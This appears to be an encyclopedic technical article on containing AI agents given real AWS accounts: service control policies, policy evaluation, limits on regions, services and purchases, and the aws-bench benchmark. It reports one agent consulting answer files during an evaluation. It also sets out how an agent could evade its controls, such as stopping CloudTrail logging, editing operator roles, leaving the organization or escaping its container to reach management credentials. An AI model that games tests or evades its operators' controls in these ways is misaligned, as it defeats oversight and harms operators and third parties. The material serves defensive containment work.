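# Containment guardrails for real cloud accounts given to AI agents

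## Why AI agents are given real cloud accounts, and what an account contains

Containment guardrails are limits that an operator sets on a cloud account before giving an AI agent the credentials to use it. An AI agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The guardrails include policies that limit what anyone in the account can do, credentials that expire, restrictions on locations, services and outbound traffic, alarms on spending, and scripts that delete everything at the end. Operators set them up in case the agent misbehaves, meaning that it takes actions they did not authorize, whether through error, manipulation by others or pursuit of its own goal.

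Developers give agents access to real cloud accounts so that the agents can build and repair infrastructure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the main provider discussed here, opened its AWS MCP Server to all customers in May 2026. @IT's *AIが生成したAWSインフラは本番環境で使えない* (2026), a report in the Japanese trade press, says that a coding agent can use this service to call more than 15,000 AWS operations with its user's existing credentials. Evaluators give agents access to learn what they can do, or would do, in a real cloud. The usual arrangement is a sandbox account, which is a real cloud account set aside for experiments, with no production data and no trusted links to other accounts.

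### One request to start a virtual machine

An account contains resources (virtual machines, storage, databases, private networks), the identities that may act on them, and a bill. Companies with many accounts group them into an organization, which in AWS has one management account and any number of member accounts. The management account owns the organization, creates the member accounts and sets their policies. AWS's *Set up an organization* describes the organization as a tree, with a root at the top, organizational units below it, and each account in exactly one unit. An operator can put all sandbox accounts in one unit and attach a policy to the unit instead of to each account.

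Suppose an agent in one of those accounts has to start a virtual machine. On AWS, it does this with the RunInstances operation of the EC2 service. The agent's command-line tool writes a short message specifying a disk image, a machine size and a number of copies, and sends it to a region, such as US East (N. Virginia), whose code is us-east-1. A region is a cluster of data centers in one part of the world with its own copy of most services. A machine started in Virginia does not appear in the list of machines in Oregon, so a person cleaning up after an agent has to check every region where the agent could have worked.

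The tool then signs the message with a credential. AWS counts a user name with a password, and a user's access keys, as long-term credentials, which work until somebody revokes them. It is more sensible to give an agent temporary credentials, which come from taking on a role. A role is an identity with permissions but no permanent password or key, and the Security Token Service (STS) issues credentials that expire for each role session. AWS uses the term "principal" for any identity that can make requests, whether a user, role or role session. The signature proves only that the sender has the secret, so AWS cannot tell from it whether a person, a script or an agent composed the request. AWS MCP Server partly separates agent requests from human ones. According to @IT, an administrator can limit calls that arrive through the server to read-only actions while the human user keeps the right to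 make changes. However, an agent with the same credentials in its shell can send requests to AWS without going through the server, and the limit does not apply to those.

The signed message arrives at the control plane, the provider's interfaces for creating, changing and deleting cloud resources. Before EC2 does anything, AWS decides whether to allow the request. It uses facts about the principal, the resource and the circumstances of the request to find the policies that apply. Some policies attach to identities and some to resources. Under the basic rule in AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS refuses the request unless at least one statement in these policies allows the action. Other policies can only restrict permissions. For example, an organization can impose a service control policy (SCP) that caps what principals in its member accounts can do, however generous their own permissions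 are.

If the request passes, EC2 boots the machine on a physical server in the chosen region and charges begin. The machine is now part of the data plane, which consists of the running resources and the traffic and data they handle. If the agent logs in to the machine and runs a program that sends packets to a stranger's web server, it makes no control-plane request for the permission system to evaluate, so only the network settings around the machine can stop the packets. A virtual machine can also have its own role, which lets software on it send further control-plane requests.

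### Why an emulator is not enough

The safest way to let an agent practice using AWS would be to give it an emulator, a program that runs on a laptop, accepts the same requests as AWS and answers with imitation resources. In November 2026 AWS released one of its own, AWS Emulator, which covers more than 200 services and needs no account, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026). An agent that uses only the emulator cannot run up an AWS bill or leave a machine running after the test.

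An agent tested on an emulator also never encounters the real permission system. Help Net Security's *AWS Emulator* reports that the tool is unsuitable for testing security because it does not evaluate resource-based policies, or those of Identity and Access Management (IAM, the AWS permission system), as AWS does. It also does not separate resources by region or account. The emulator can answer the earlier RunInstances request with an imitation machine, but the step in which AWS checks the policies is missing or different. If an agent stays within its limits in the emulator, that is little evidence that the limits would have stopped it on AWS. If it goes outside them, it may have done something AWS would have refused.

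The agents that built AWS Emulator needed access to real AWS to do it. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, says that autonomous agents wrote all of the code and that his team at AWS reviewed none of it. In his first prompt, he told the agent to write tests and revise them until they passed against real AWS, and only then to build an emulator that passed the same tests.

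Other emulators do better on permissions. LocalStack, which is independent of AWS, can evaluate identity policies, resource policies, permissions boundaries and SCPs together. However, according to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Enforcement*, this checking is off by default, which leaves every interface open without authentication. LocalStack's *IAM Coverage* lists only one supported condition key, the one for the source of a request, and no support for policy variables. AWS customers normally write a region limit as a condition on the requested region, so an emulator with that list could not test one. AWS also offers a policy simulator, which sends no real requests. According to AWS, it reports whether a given identity's policies allow or deny a given action, optionally taking one permissions boundary at a time into account. The simulator is good for individual actions the operator has thought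 to check, but much weaker on the long sequences of requests that an agent may try, in which an early step changes the permissions that govern a later one.

### aws-bench

AWS (2026) announced a research preview of aws-bench, an open-source benchmark for agents that work on AWS infrastructure, on July 24. Each test case pairs a question in ordinary language with a defined state of cloud resources and a known correct answer. The cases include investigating, troubleshooting and creating infrastructure. The benchmark is a useful example because the cloud provider itself designed how an unfamiliar agent gets access to a real account.

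A run begins with a scenario, a set of resources that the benchmark defines in code as stacks (groups of resources that AWS creates and deletes together). According to InfoQ's *AWS Releases Aws-Bench to Evaluate Agents on Cloud Tasks*, the benchmark deploys the scenario into isolated, disposable AWS accounts. The agent then works in a container, a walled-off environment on the evaluator's computer, with credentials limited to the task. Afterwards, a verifier scores the result, either by using a program to check the live state of the account or by having a second language model judge the answer.

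Classmethod's *I Tried the aws-bench Diagnostic Tasks with Almost Zero AWS Costs* (2026) describes how the Japanese cloud firm rebuilt a small version of aws-bench in one existing account. In one task, the agent had to explain why a workflow kept failing, and the planted fault was an input that lacked a required field. The agent held temporary credentials for a read-only role, which the operator passed into its container as environment variables. The prompt also told it not to create, update, delete or invoke anything. An agent can ignore that instruction, but AWS will still refuse a write request from a read-only role. On the first attempt, before there was a container, the operator had run the agent in the project folder with every tool trusted, and the logs contained traces of it consulting the answer files. Neither the role nor the instruction covered this, and permissions in a cloud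 account don't control what an agent can do on the computer it runs on.

Scoring is the less reliable part of the design. InfoQ reports that the language-model judge scores most tasks, and AWS's documentation warns that state left over from earlier work can cause unwanted passes. In Classmethod's *I Looked into Why Kiro CLI Failed* (2026), 17 models attempted one recovery task three times each. The judge received the agent's answer and the reference answer, but no information about the account. It passed 12 of the 51 answers, and by Classmethod's count 10 of those 12 offered no recovery step that AWS would accept in the actual situation. This was only one task of 134, and Classmethod checked the text against AWS's documentation without running the commands. But a judge that receives only the written answer cannot check whether the proposed fix works or detect anything else the agent did in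 the account, so an evaluator looking for misbehavior needs the account's live state and logs.

InfoQ notes that to run the benchmark as AWS intends, an evaluator needs credentials that can access the organization's management account and manage its member accounts and organizational units. Such credentials typically allow their holder to create accounts and move them between units, which can change the policies that apply to them. The software that runs the test uses these credentials, often on the same computer as the agent's container. An agent that escaped the container and found them might be able to loosen its own guardrails. The container therefore matters as much as any cloud policy, and an evaluator would do well to run such tests from an organization that contains nothing else.

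### An agent with six hours and 200 dollars

Classmethod's read-only agent was a fairly easy case because it could look and pass on what it saw, but could not start a machine. Tasks that involve building infrastructure need much broader permissions. For example, an operator might give an agent six hours in an empty AWS account, with one permitted region, a budget of 200 dollars and an administrator-like role. The role lets the agent create, change and delete nearly anything in the account, including other roles. It is this broad because functions and virtual machines commonly need their own roles, and listing every permitted action in advance would block a good deal of legitimate work. The budget averages about 33 dollars an hour, but the agent does not have to spend it evenly.

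If this agent misbehaves, the guardrails have five harms to bound:

- Spending. The 200 dollars is at first only a figure in the operator's plan. An account does not stop working when its charges pass a planned sum, unless the operator has built something to stop it.
- Survival after the run. The agent's credentials may expire at the sixth hour, but machines, scheduled jobs and new identities that it made do not expire with them. They can go on costing money, and can go on acting.
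- Reach into the operator's other accounts. The sandbox account starts with no trusted links, and the danger is that the agent finds or makes one. The management account would be the worst place for it to arrive.
- Harm to third parties, such as break-ins, floods of traffic or spam sent from machines in the account.
- Loss or leakage of data. An empty account still fills up during the run with task files, results and logs, any of which the agent could destroy or copy elsewhere. Credentials and confidential instructions can leak too.

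Limiting one of these harms does not necessarily limit the others. A perfectly enforced 200-dollar spending cap would do almost nothing to protect a stranger whose server the agent attacks from one cheap machine. An agent with no internet access could still buy the most expensive hardware its quotas allow.

### What AWS permits on a customer's own account

An agent that harms third parties can also put its operator in breach of the provider's rules. AWS's Acceptable Use Policy (2021) forbids customers to use AWS services to violate the security, integrity or availability of any user, network or computer, or to "facilitate or allow others" to do so. The policy contains no exception for experiments. AWS's Customer Agreement makes the customer responsible for activity under the account, including that of third parties, and for configuring the services securely. An operator could therefore hardly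 answer a complaint by saying that nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. AWS may remove or disable whatever breaks the policy. When judging a violation, it may consider the processes the customer had in place to prevent one, so well-documented guardrails might count in the operator's favor.

According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, customers may attack their own AWS infrastructure without asking first, as long as they keep to a list of permitted services. The 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* listed eight services and excluded any security assessment of AWS's infrastructure or of the services themselves. Some products are not on the list. AWS does not support customer penetration tests of Connect Customer, for example, because of the risk of damage. Under AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy*, only an AWS partner company may carry out simulated denial-of-service attacks,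 which flood a target with traffic.

The rules allow the agent with six hours to do a fair amount of testing. The operator can place a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine in the sandbox account and have the agent try to break into it. On a plain reading of the rules, the operator can also check whether its own policies refuse the requests they should refuse. The operator may not have the agent look for defects in the AWS software that evaluates those policies, and would be in breach even if the agent did this unasked. Under the 2022 wording, AWS forwards any abuse report about a test to the customer, which can help during a six-hour run only if someone is reading the mailbox.

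## Service control policies

An agent with an administrator-like role can rewrite most of the rules inside its own account, but not service control policies (SCPs), which the operator sets in the management account. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they limit the permissions of even a member account's root user, the identity with full access that comes with a new account. If the agent creates a second role in its account and gives it every AWS permission, the same limits apply to that role.

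### How AWS decides a request

AWS (2025) sets out the checks in order. AWS first searches the applicable policies of every type for a Deny statement that matches the request. One match is enough for a refusal, whatever the other policies allow. If there is no match, the request still has to pass these checks:

1. Resource control policies (RCPs), which cap what anyone can do to resources in member accounts, must allow it.
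2. SCPs must allow it.
3. A policy attached to the identity or to the resource must grant it.
4. If the identity has a permissions boundary, which caps one user or role, the boundary must allow it.
5. If somebody supplied a session policy when the agent took on its role, to narrow that one session, the session policy must allow it.

The same rule can be written with sets. Let I be the set of requests that the identity's policies allow, and R the set that the resource's policies allow. Let C, S, B and P be the sets that the RCPs, SCPs, permissions boundary and session policy allow, and let D be the set of requests that match a Deny in any of them. A cap that does not exist counts as the set of all requests. For a request within one account, AWS allows

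**((I ∪ R) ∩ C ∩ S ∩ B ∩ P) \ D**

AWS allows a request only if an identity-based or resource-based policy grants it, all four caps (SCPs, resource control policies, permissions boundaries and session policies) permit it, and no policy explicitly denies it. An agent that can edit its own role can expand its identity-based permissions, and it can expand its resource-based permissions by writing policies for resources it creates. Without access to the management account, it cannot expand what SCPs or resource control policies permit, or remove a Deny from an SCP.

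The formula has some exceptions. If a resource's policy allows an action for a specific role session, AWS permits it even if the boundary and the session policy leave it out. C, S and D still apply, so prohibiting an action in an SCP is more reliable than omitting it from a boundary. The rule is stricter for using encryption keys and assuming roles, because the key's or role's own policy must explicitly allow the principal.

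Suppose that two hours into its run, the example agent asks CloudTrail, the AWS service that records requests, to stop logging to a trail (a continuing log) that the operator set up in the sandbox account. The operator has no resource control policies and has kept the default service control policies, which allow everything. The agent's administrator-like role grants StopLogging, no policy denies it, and there is no permissions boundary or session policy to limit the role. AWS therefore allows the request, and CloudTrail stops recording to that trail for the remaining four hours.

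If the operator had attached an SCP that denies StopLogging on that trail, the request would still be in I, and in S because of the default Allow. But it would also be in D, so AWS would refuse it during the first search. The agent would gain nothing by giving itself another policy that allows StopLogging, because its permissions already included the action.

### Inheritance from the root to the account

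The set S is itself an intersection. For an account in a sandbox unit directly under the root, it is

**S = S(root) ∩ S(unit) ∩ S(account)**

Each term is the union of what the SCPs attached at that level allow. Each unit above the account adds a term, and AWS permits up to five levels of units. AWS's *SCP evaluation* states that an action therefore needs an Allow at every level on the path, including the account itself, while a Deny at any level blocks it. Lower levels can only narrow what higher levels permit, so a policy attached to one account cannot undo a limit meant for the whole organization.

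AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess, which allows everything, to the root and to every unit and account. An operator who removes that policy from the sandbox unit and leaves only Deny statements there blocks every action in every account below. In one of AWS's examples, the root policy denies S3, the AWS storage service, and a unit below it allows only S3, so an account in that unit can use no service.

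For the agent with six hours, the operator can leave FullAWSAccess at all three levels and attach the guardrails to the sandbox unit as Deny statements. The guardrails apply to a new sandbox account as soon as it enters the unit, but not to an account left in another unit by mistake, so it is worth checking an account's place in the tree before each run.

### Allow-lists and deny-lists

This arrangement is a deny-list, which leaves everything open except what the operator has named. The operator can instead create an allow-list by replacing FullAWSAccess with a policy that allows only certain services. The difference matters most for services the operator forgot or AWS has yet to launch, which a deny-list leaves open to the agent.

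AWS recommends Deny statements for most purposes. Its *Unlock new possibilities* advises one broad Allow with several targeted Denies, because Allows at the same level add up. If one SCP allows virtual machines only in Virginia and another at the same level allows them anywhere, the agent can start them anywhere. Deny statements don't interfere with one another in this way. Allow statements have become easier to get wrong since September 2025, when SCPs began to accept conditions in them. Towards the Cloud, a consultancy, points out that a conditional Allow restricts nothing at a level where FullAWSAccess is still attached.

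An operator can combine an allow-list with a deny-list. One of AWS's sample policies allows three services and also denies leaving the organization. The combination is probably the safest option against a misbehaving agent, because somebody soon notices when an omission from the allow-list blocks legitimate work, while a gap in the deny-list may go unnoticed until an agent uses it. Setup takes longer when the task is open-ended, as the example agent's is. Under either approach, the operator should write the prohibitions that protect the guardrails as Denies, so that no later Allow can cancel them.

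### Statements that protect the guardrails

An SCP against expensive machines is of little use if the agent can take its account out of the organization. The operator therefore needs some statements that protect the other controls. The following policy adapts AWS's published examples to an operator whose trails and roles have names beginning with "operator-":

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
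  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "StayInOrganization",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "organizations:LeaveOrganization",
        "organizations:AcceptHandshake",
        "account:CloseAccount"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "KeepLogging",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
        "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail",
        "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
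        "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudtrail:*:*:trail/operator-*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/operator-admin"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectOperatorRoles",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreateRole",
        "iam:UpdateRole",
        "iam:DeleteRole",
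        "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePolicy",
        "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
        "iam:DetachRolePolicy",
        "iam:DeleteRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/operator-*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/operator-admin"
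        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement keeps the account in the organization, where the SCPs apply. "Handshake" is AWS's term for an invitation between an organization and an account. An account used to have to leave its organization and stand alone before joining another, but AWS introduced direct transfers in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). AWS's migration guide (AWS, 2025) still lists LeaveOrganization among the permissions an account needs, so denying that action alone may well be enough, but also denying acceptance of invitations has no downside for the operator.

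Even without this statement, the example agent could not easily take its account out of the organization. To move to another organization, the account needs an invitation from that organization's management account, so somebody outside would have to cooperate. AWS also makes an account created inside an organization wait at least four days before it can leave, which protects a new account throughout a six-hour run but not a sandbox account that the operator reuses for months. The operator could easily miss a departure, because AWS logs a member account's acceptance of an invitation in that account and not in the management account.

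The second statement covers four actions that can stop a log or reduce what it records. Control Tower, AWS's service for setting up and governing many accounts, covers the same four. According to AWS's *Mandatory controls*, Control Tower also protects the settings of AWS Config (which records how resources change), the retention period of log groups, and the rules that trigger notifications. For storage buckets in the central log account, it denies changes to access policies, encryption and lifecycle rules (which can delete old files automatically). An operator whose alarms or deletion scripts run inside the sandbox account needs similar statements to protect them.

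The Deny statement in one of Control Tower's newer bucket policies does not cover deleting individual log files, so the files are safe only if the bucket's other permissions stop the agent from deleting them. The simplest solution is to send the logs to an account where the agent has no permissions.

The third statement protects the roles the operator uses to monitor the account and clean it up. Without it, the agent could delete such a role and lock the operator out, or change the role's trust policy, which lists who may take it on. The weakest part of the design is the condition at the end, which exempts one administrator role. AWS compares only the role's name, so the statement must also stop the agent from creating roles that match the protected pattern. The short sample in AWS's *General examples* (2025) does not block role creation, but the Control Tower version does. The exempt role's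 trust policy should admit only an identity outside the sandbox account, because the second and third statements would not apply to an agent that took on this role.

Exemptions tend to multiply. An earlier version of Control Tower's rule blocked the creation of a role that Control Tower needed in newly enrolled accounts. AWS fixed this by exempting a second family of roles, and then had to protect those roles from changes too. An operator can avoid the problem by creating the roles before moving the account into the sandbox unit.

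These statements need careful testing, because sending a real LeaveOrganization request removes the account from the organization if the SCP is not attached where the operator thought. The consultancy Towards the Cloud recommends using the AWS policy simulator, and says the simulator has been able to evaluate SCPs since July 2026. The simulator does not evaluate RCPs or show which SCP statement produced the result.

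Refused requests are useful evidence during a run. CloudTrail records them with an error message that usually includes the type of policy responsible, and Towards the Cloud reports that AWS has been adding the policy's identifier, service by service, since January 2026. An agent building infrastructure has almost no innocent reason to try to stop the log or change an operator role, so an operator can set an alert for those attempts. The agent gets the same error message, so it learns that an organization policy blocked it, and sometimes which one, and can try something else.

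### What SCPs do not bind

SCPs have no effect on users or roles in the management account, so an agent should never work there. They do apply to member accounts to which the organization has delegated administrative tasks. An agent in a sandbox account could also obtain credentials for the management account, such as those that aws-bench uses. With sufficient permissions, it could then disable SCPs for the entire organization in one request. AWS detaches all SCPs when this happens. If the operator enables them again, AWS restores only FullAWSAccess, and the operator has to reattach the rest by hand.

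**Service-linked roles.** Many AWS services act in a customer's account through a service-linked role, whose permissions AWS defines and the customer cannot edit. SCPs do not restrict these roles, so an agent that may configure such a service can cause some actions that an SCP would deny if the agent requested them directly. The role's permissions limit what those actions can be. An operator who denies an action should also check which services can perform it on a customer's behalf, and deny the agent the requests that would make them do so.

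AWS also has declarative policies, which fix a service's settings and, unlike service control policies, apply to service-linked roles. AWS's *Declarative policies* lists settings for virtual machines and their networks, including internet access, permitted disk images and public sharing of images and disk copies. None of the listed settings limits the number or size of machines, so these policies help more against leaks than overspending.

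**Outside principals.** An SCP restricts only the identities in an account, so the account's resources can still be open to others. In AWS's example, a storage bucket's policy admits users from an account outside the organization, and the SCP on the bucket's own account does not apply to them. A misbehaving agent could share its task files with an outsider this way, and the outsider could keep reading them after the agent's credentials expired. An SCP can deny the agent's request to open the bucket. If the bucket is already open, an RCP can limit the outsider's access.

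A few tasks are also exempt from SCPs, whoever performs them. One is using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay people to do small jobs online. An agent that can hire people this way can get help with steps it cannot do itself, so an operator who wants to prevent this needs another control. The root user can also sign up for AWS's Enterprise support plan despite any SCP, which is another reason to keep root credentials away from the agent.

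### Higher quotas and AWS-managed policies

SCPs have length limits, which used to force operators to choose among protections. On May 15, 2026, AWS (2026) raised the number of SCPs that can be attached to a root, unit or account from 5 to 10, and the maximum size of each from 5,120 to 10,240 characters. This quadrupled the total space at each level, from 25,600 to 102,400 characters. One of the ten slots normally goes to FullAWSAccess. Inherited policies don't count against the limit, so the root, the sandbox unit and the account each have their own ten. AWS does not raise these limits on request.

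The extra room helps because a careful Deny statement lists its actions individually. An emergency policy that AWS applies to some customers as they near a spending limit lists well over 100 actions. Operators now have little reason to leave out the log and role protections to save space, though a long policy is harder to check.

AWS has also begun to write such policies itself. *Managed policies for your organization* describes a new kind of AWS setup, organized in "projects" and so far open to a limited number of customers. Each project comes with an SCP that nobody in the project can change. One statement, labeled BlockOrgEscape, denies leaving the organization, accepting an invitation, closing the account and creating a separate instance of AWS's sign-in service. A second statement protects AWS-managed roles. Other SCPs restrict regions and account settings, and AWS removes some of them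 when the customer activates advanced features.

The main attraction for an operator with access is that AWS maintains the policies and no one in the project can loosen the permanent ones. However, AWS wrote them to protect its own defaults. The permanent policy does not mention CloudTrail, and it protects only roles under a path that AWS reserves for itself. An operator who gave the example agent a project would still have to protect the log and the cleanup role by other means.

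## Restricting regions, services and purchases

Operators use further SCPs to limit which regions an agent can work in, which services it can use and what it can buy. The SCPs that protect the log and the operator's roles do not stop an agent from spending money or spreading to other regions and services.

Regions come first because each has its own list of machines, and an operator can easily forget to check a region they don't use. The billing console can show which regions have something running, as Securosis notes, but a machine has already cost money by the time it appears on a bill.

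Possible spending also grows with the number of regions. Service quotas are AWS's ceilings on how much of a resource an account can use, and according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, AWS sets the defaults region by region. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives a default of 5 virtual processors (vCPUs) for standard machines, and zero for machines with graphics processors and other special hardware. AWS's *Plan your deployment* lists at least 13 regions in which customers can run AWS's own sandbox product. For the agent with six hours, the default quota therefore allows:

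- in one region, 5 vCPUs × 6 hours = 30 vCPU-hours
- in 13 regions, 5 vCPUs × 13 × 6 hours = 390 vCPU-hours

Spread over six hours and 13 regions, the 200-dollar budget averages only 2.56 dollars an hour in each region, which is easy to overlook. Standard machines in a new account would probably not use up the budget, because the quotas allow 390 vCPU-hours, which would have to cost 51 cents each. But EC2 raises these quotas automatically as an account uses more, so a sandbox account that the operator has reused for months may allow far more. Many other paid services also have regional quotas, which multiply across regions in the same way.

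### A region restriction, line by line

The following SCP, shortened from a sample that AWS publishes, keeps the agent in Oregon:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OregonOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": [
        "iam:*",
        "sts:*",
        "cloudfront:*",
        "route53:*"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
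          "aws:RequestedRegion": "us-west-2"
        },
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/operator-admin"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

- `Effect` and `NotAction` together deny every action except those on the list, which other policies must still allow.
- `Resource` applies the denial to every resource.
- `StringNotEquals` limits the denial to requests sent to a region other than Oregon. According to AWS, every request carries the `aws:RequestedRegion` key, so the agent cannot avoid the check by leaving it out.
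- `ArnNotLike` exempts the operator's administrator role, which has to search other regions and clean them up.

The denial applies only when both conditions are true. AWS refuses an agent's request for a machine in Frankfurt because the action is not on the list, the region is not Oregon and the role is not the operator's. The SCP does not shut down machines that were already running in Frankfurt when the operator attached it.

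Control Tower offers a ready-made region restriction for a single organizational unit, with configurable regions, exempt roles and exempt actions. AWS's *Region deny control applied to the OU* warns that Control Tower checks the syntax of these settings but not whether they make sense. A misspelled region name would therefore block the agent everywhere, which the operator would notice. An exempt-role pattern that accidentally matches the agent's role would lift the restriction for the agent, possibly without anyone noticing.

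### Global services and what their exemption leaves open

Some AWS services are global, with a single endpoint in Virginia. AWS lists IAM, the content-delivery service CloudFront, the domain-name service Route 53, and AWS Support. When an agent in Oregon creates an IAM role, its request goes to Virginia, so a strict region rule would block it. The agent then could not give functions or virtual machines their own roles, which would prevent much of the work that justified giving it an administrator-like role.

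An operator who permits Virginia instead of Oregon doesn't need an exemption for IAM, because IAM requests go to Virginia. However, every other service with its endpoint in Virginia also passes the region check. Permitting Oregon is stricter, because the agent can then reach only the global services that the operator lists.

The list of exempt services should be as short as the task allows, because a missing entry only blocks a service, while an unnecessary one lets the agent use it in any region. AWS's sample list has more than 40 entries, and AWS warns that it may lack the latest global services. The sample exempts the whole of the Key Management Service, which stores encryption keys and has endpoints in many regions, so an agent under that policy could create keys in any of them. AWS includes this exemption for customers who use the service with a global one such as CloudFront. The operator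 can also remove STS from the list if the agent is set to use its regional endpoints.

AWS's sample region restriction and the Control Tower version both exempt the marketplace, domain registration and Shield, a paid service that protects against denial-of-service attacks. The Control Tower version also exempts Savings Plans, and AWS has kept all four exemptions in the equivalent control for a whole organization. A region restriction copied from AWS therefore doesn't prevent an agent from making large purchases.

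Control Tower also exempts account settings, including the request to enable a region that AWS leaves off by default. AWS publishes a separate Deny for enabling and disabling regions, which is worth adding.

Even for services that are not exempt, the rule checks only which region the agent sends a request to. AWS warns that some storage operations sent to a permitted region can create or copy data in another region, and it provides a separate condition key for the location of new storage buckets.

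### Denied services and permitted services

Restricting an agent to AWS's Oregon region still leaves hundreds of services available to it, and an operator who relies on a deny-list has to review each new service AWS launches.

A UK government sandbox combines a list of permitted services with specific denials. co-cddo's *Repository Inventory* (2026) describes the sandbox as a platform of many AWS accounts for local government experiments. According to co-cddo's *Service Control Policies* (2026), the list permits roughly 140 services and denies the rest. The operators chose services that can be cleaned up by aws-nuke, a program that deletes everything in an account. The same test is sensible for an agent's account because it stops the agent from creating things that the operator can't remove automatically.

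The list of permitted services includes SageMaker, for machine learning, and Redshift, for large databases, both of which can be expensive. A second policy therefore denies SageMaker training jobs and Redshift clusters, along with the costly operations of many other services. The list blocks new services, but an entry such as `sagemaker:*` allows every new SageMaker feature as soon as AWS launches it. The operators could list individual actions instead, as they did for Textract, which extracts text from documents, but such a list takes more work to maintain.

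One SCP now has enough space for a long list of permitted services. At about 20 characters per entry, 140 services take up 2,800 of its 10,240 characters. Knowing which services the agent will need is harder. AWS's *Service control policy examples* suggests narrowing SCPs with IAM's record of which services an account has used. An evaluator could carry out the task once in a trial account and permit the services in that record. An agent may solve the task differently but equally well, so the evaluator should also permit reasonable alternatives.

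### Machine types and sizes

Denying EC2 altogether would make many tasks impossible, so operators limit which machines an agent can start. AWS's *Set Up Test and Production Workload Guardrails* has a sample that permits only one family of machines. This version permits a few small types:

```json
{
  "Sid": "SmallMachinesOnly",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
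  "Condition": {
    "StringNotLike": {
      "ec2:InstanceType": ["t3.*", "m5.large", "m5.xlarge"]
    }
  }
}
```

AWS refuses the launch if the requested machine type matches none of the three patterns. It would refuse every launch if the `Resource` line were set to `"*"`, because a launch also involves a disk image, a network and other resources that have no machine type. A negative condition such as `StringNotLike` counts as true when the key is missing.

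The region key works for all services, but AWS explains that `ec2:InstanceType` applies only to certain EC2 actions. Databases, disks and caches each need their own statement. The UK sandbox has these limits:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Listed types only, none larger than "xlarge" |
| Disks | 500 GB each, without the two types that guarantee a set speed |
| Managed databases | Two low-cost families, and selected larger types up to "xlarge" |
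| Caches | Two low-cost families and two "large" types |
| Auto Scaling groups, which add machines automatically | 10 machines per group |
| Node groups for Kubernetes, which runs containers | 5 machines per group |

Another statement denies graphics processors and very large machines by name. It has no effect while the list of permitted types is in force, but it would still block them if somebody loosened that list.

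AWS checks these conditions against one request at a time and does not count what already exists. An agent limited to small machines can still start many of them, and an agent limited to 10 machines per group can create more groups. The operator should also check which other requests can change a machine's size or have AWS launch a machine for the agent.

Some costs cannot be limited with an SCP condition. co-cddo's *Terraform SCP Management* (2026) lists no SCP key for the memory of Lambda functions (short programs that AWS runs on request), the volume of logs, or the pay-per-request mode of the DynamoDB database. The operators instead wrote a program that deletes pay-per-request tables shortly after somebody creates them.

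co-cddo puts the most an account can spend at about 250 dollars a day. Of this, 145 dollars is for machines, disks, databases and caches, which SCPs limit by size. The other 105 dollars is for services whose spending the operators limit mainly through budgets. Even the 145 dollars depends on an assumption about how many machines and disks an account can have, because the size limits alone do not set a maximum.

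### Purchases that commit money at once

An agent that starts an expensive machine spends money by the second, and the charges for the machine end when somebody shuts it down. With some other requests, the customer owes the whole sum as soon as AWS accepts:

- Reserved capacity. A customer commits to pay for particular machines or database servers over a long term, usually at a discount.
- Savings Plans. A customer promises to spend a set amount per hour for one or three years in return for lower prices. A promise of only 3 cents an hour comes to 263 dollars over a year, more than the example agent's whole budget.
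- Marketplace subscriptions. Other companies sell software through AWS, sometimes on long contracts, and a subscription also commits the customer to the seller's terms.
- Domain names. A registration lasts at least a year, so the name outlives the run. An agent could also use it to deceive third parties.

An alarm is no use here. It can only report a purchase that has already happened, and there is no machine for the operator to stop. The debt also survives the expiry of the agent's credentials and the deletion of everything in the account. AWS may agree to reverse a mistaken purchase, but an operator can't plan on it. The only dependable control is to refuse the request:

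```json
{
  "Sid": "NoPurchases",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "ec2:Purchase*",
    "rds:Purchase*",
    "elasticache:Purchase*",
    "redshift:Purchase*",
    "dynamodb:Purchase*",
    "savingsplans:CreateSavingsPlan",
    "aws-marketplace:Subscribe",
    "route53domains:*",
    "shield:CreateSubscription"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The wildcards cover the different kinds of reservation in each service, and any that AWS adds later under a name beginning with "Purchase". The statement exempts no roles, because nobody has a good reason to make these purchases from a sandbox account. The list is incomplete, so the operator should look for similar requests in every other service the agent may use.

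Sandboxes commonly deny purchases. ecosyste.ms' *aws-scps-for-sandbox-and-training-accounts* describes a public collection of service control policies (SCPs) that deny requests with "long-term financial effects". The UK sandbox denies reservations, Savings Plans, Shield subscriptions and domain registration. Denying purchases rarely interferes with a technical task, unlike limiting regions and services.

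### When a task needs something the guardrails block

aws-bench includes a group of tasks on virtual machines in several regions, according to InfoQ, and the benchmark's setup currently works only from Virginia. Such a task might ask the agent to find out why an application in Oregon cannot reach its database in Virginia. If the operator permits only Virginia, the agent can examine the database, but AWS refuses every request about the machine in Oregon. Even an excellent agent would fail, and an evaluator who looked only at the score might blame the agent's ability.

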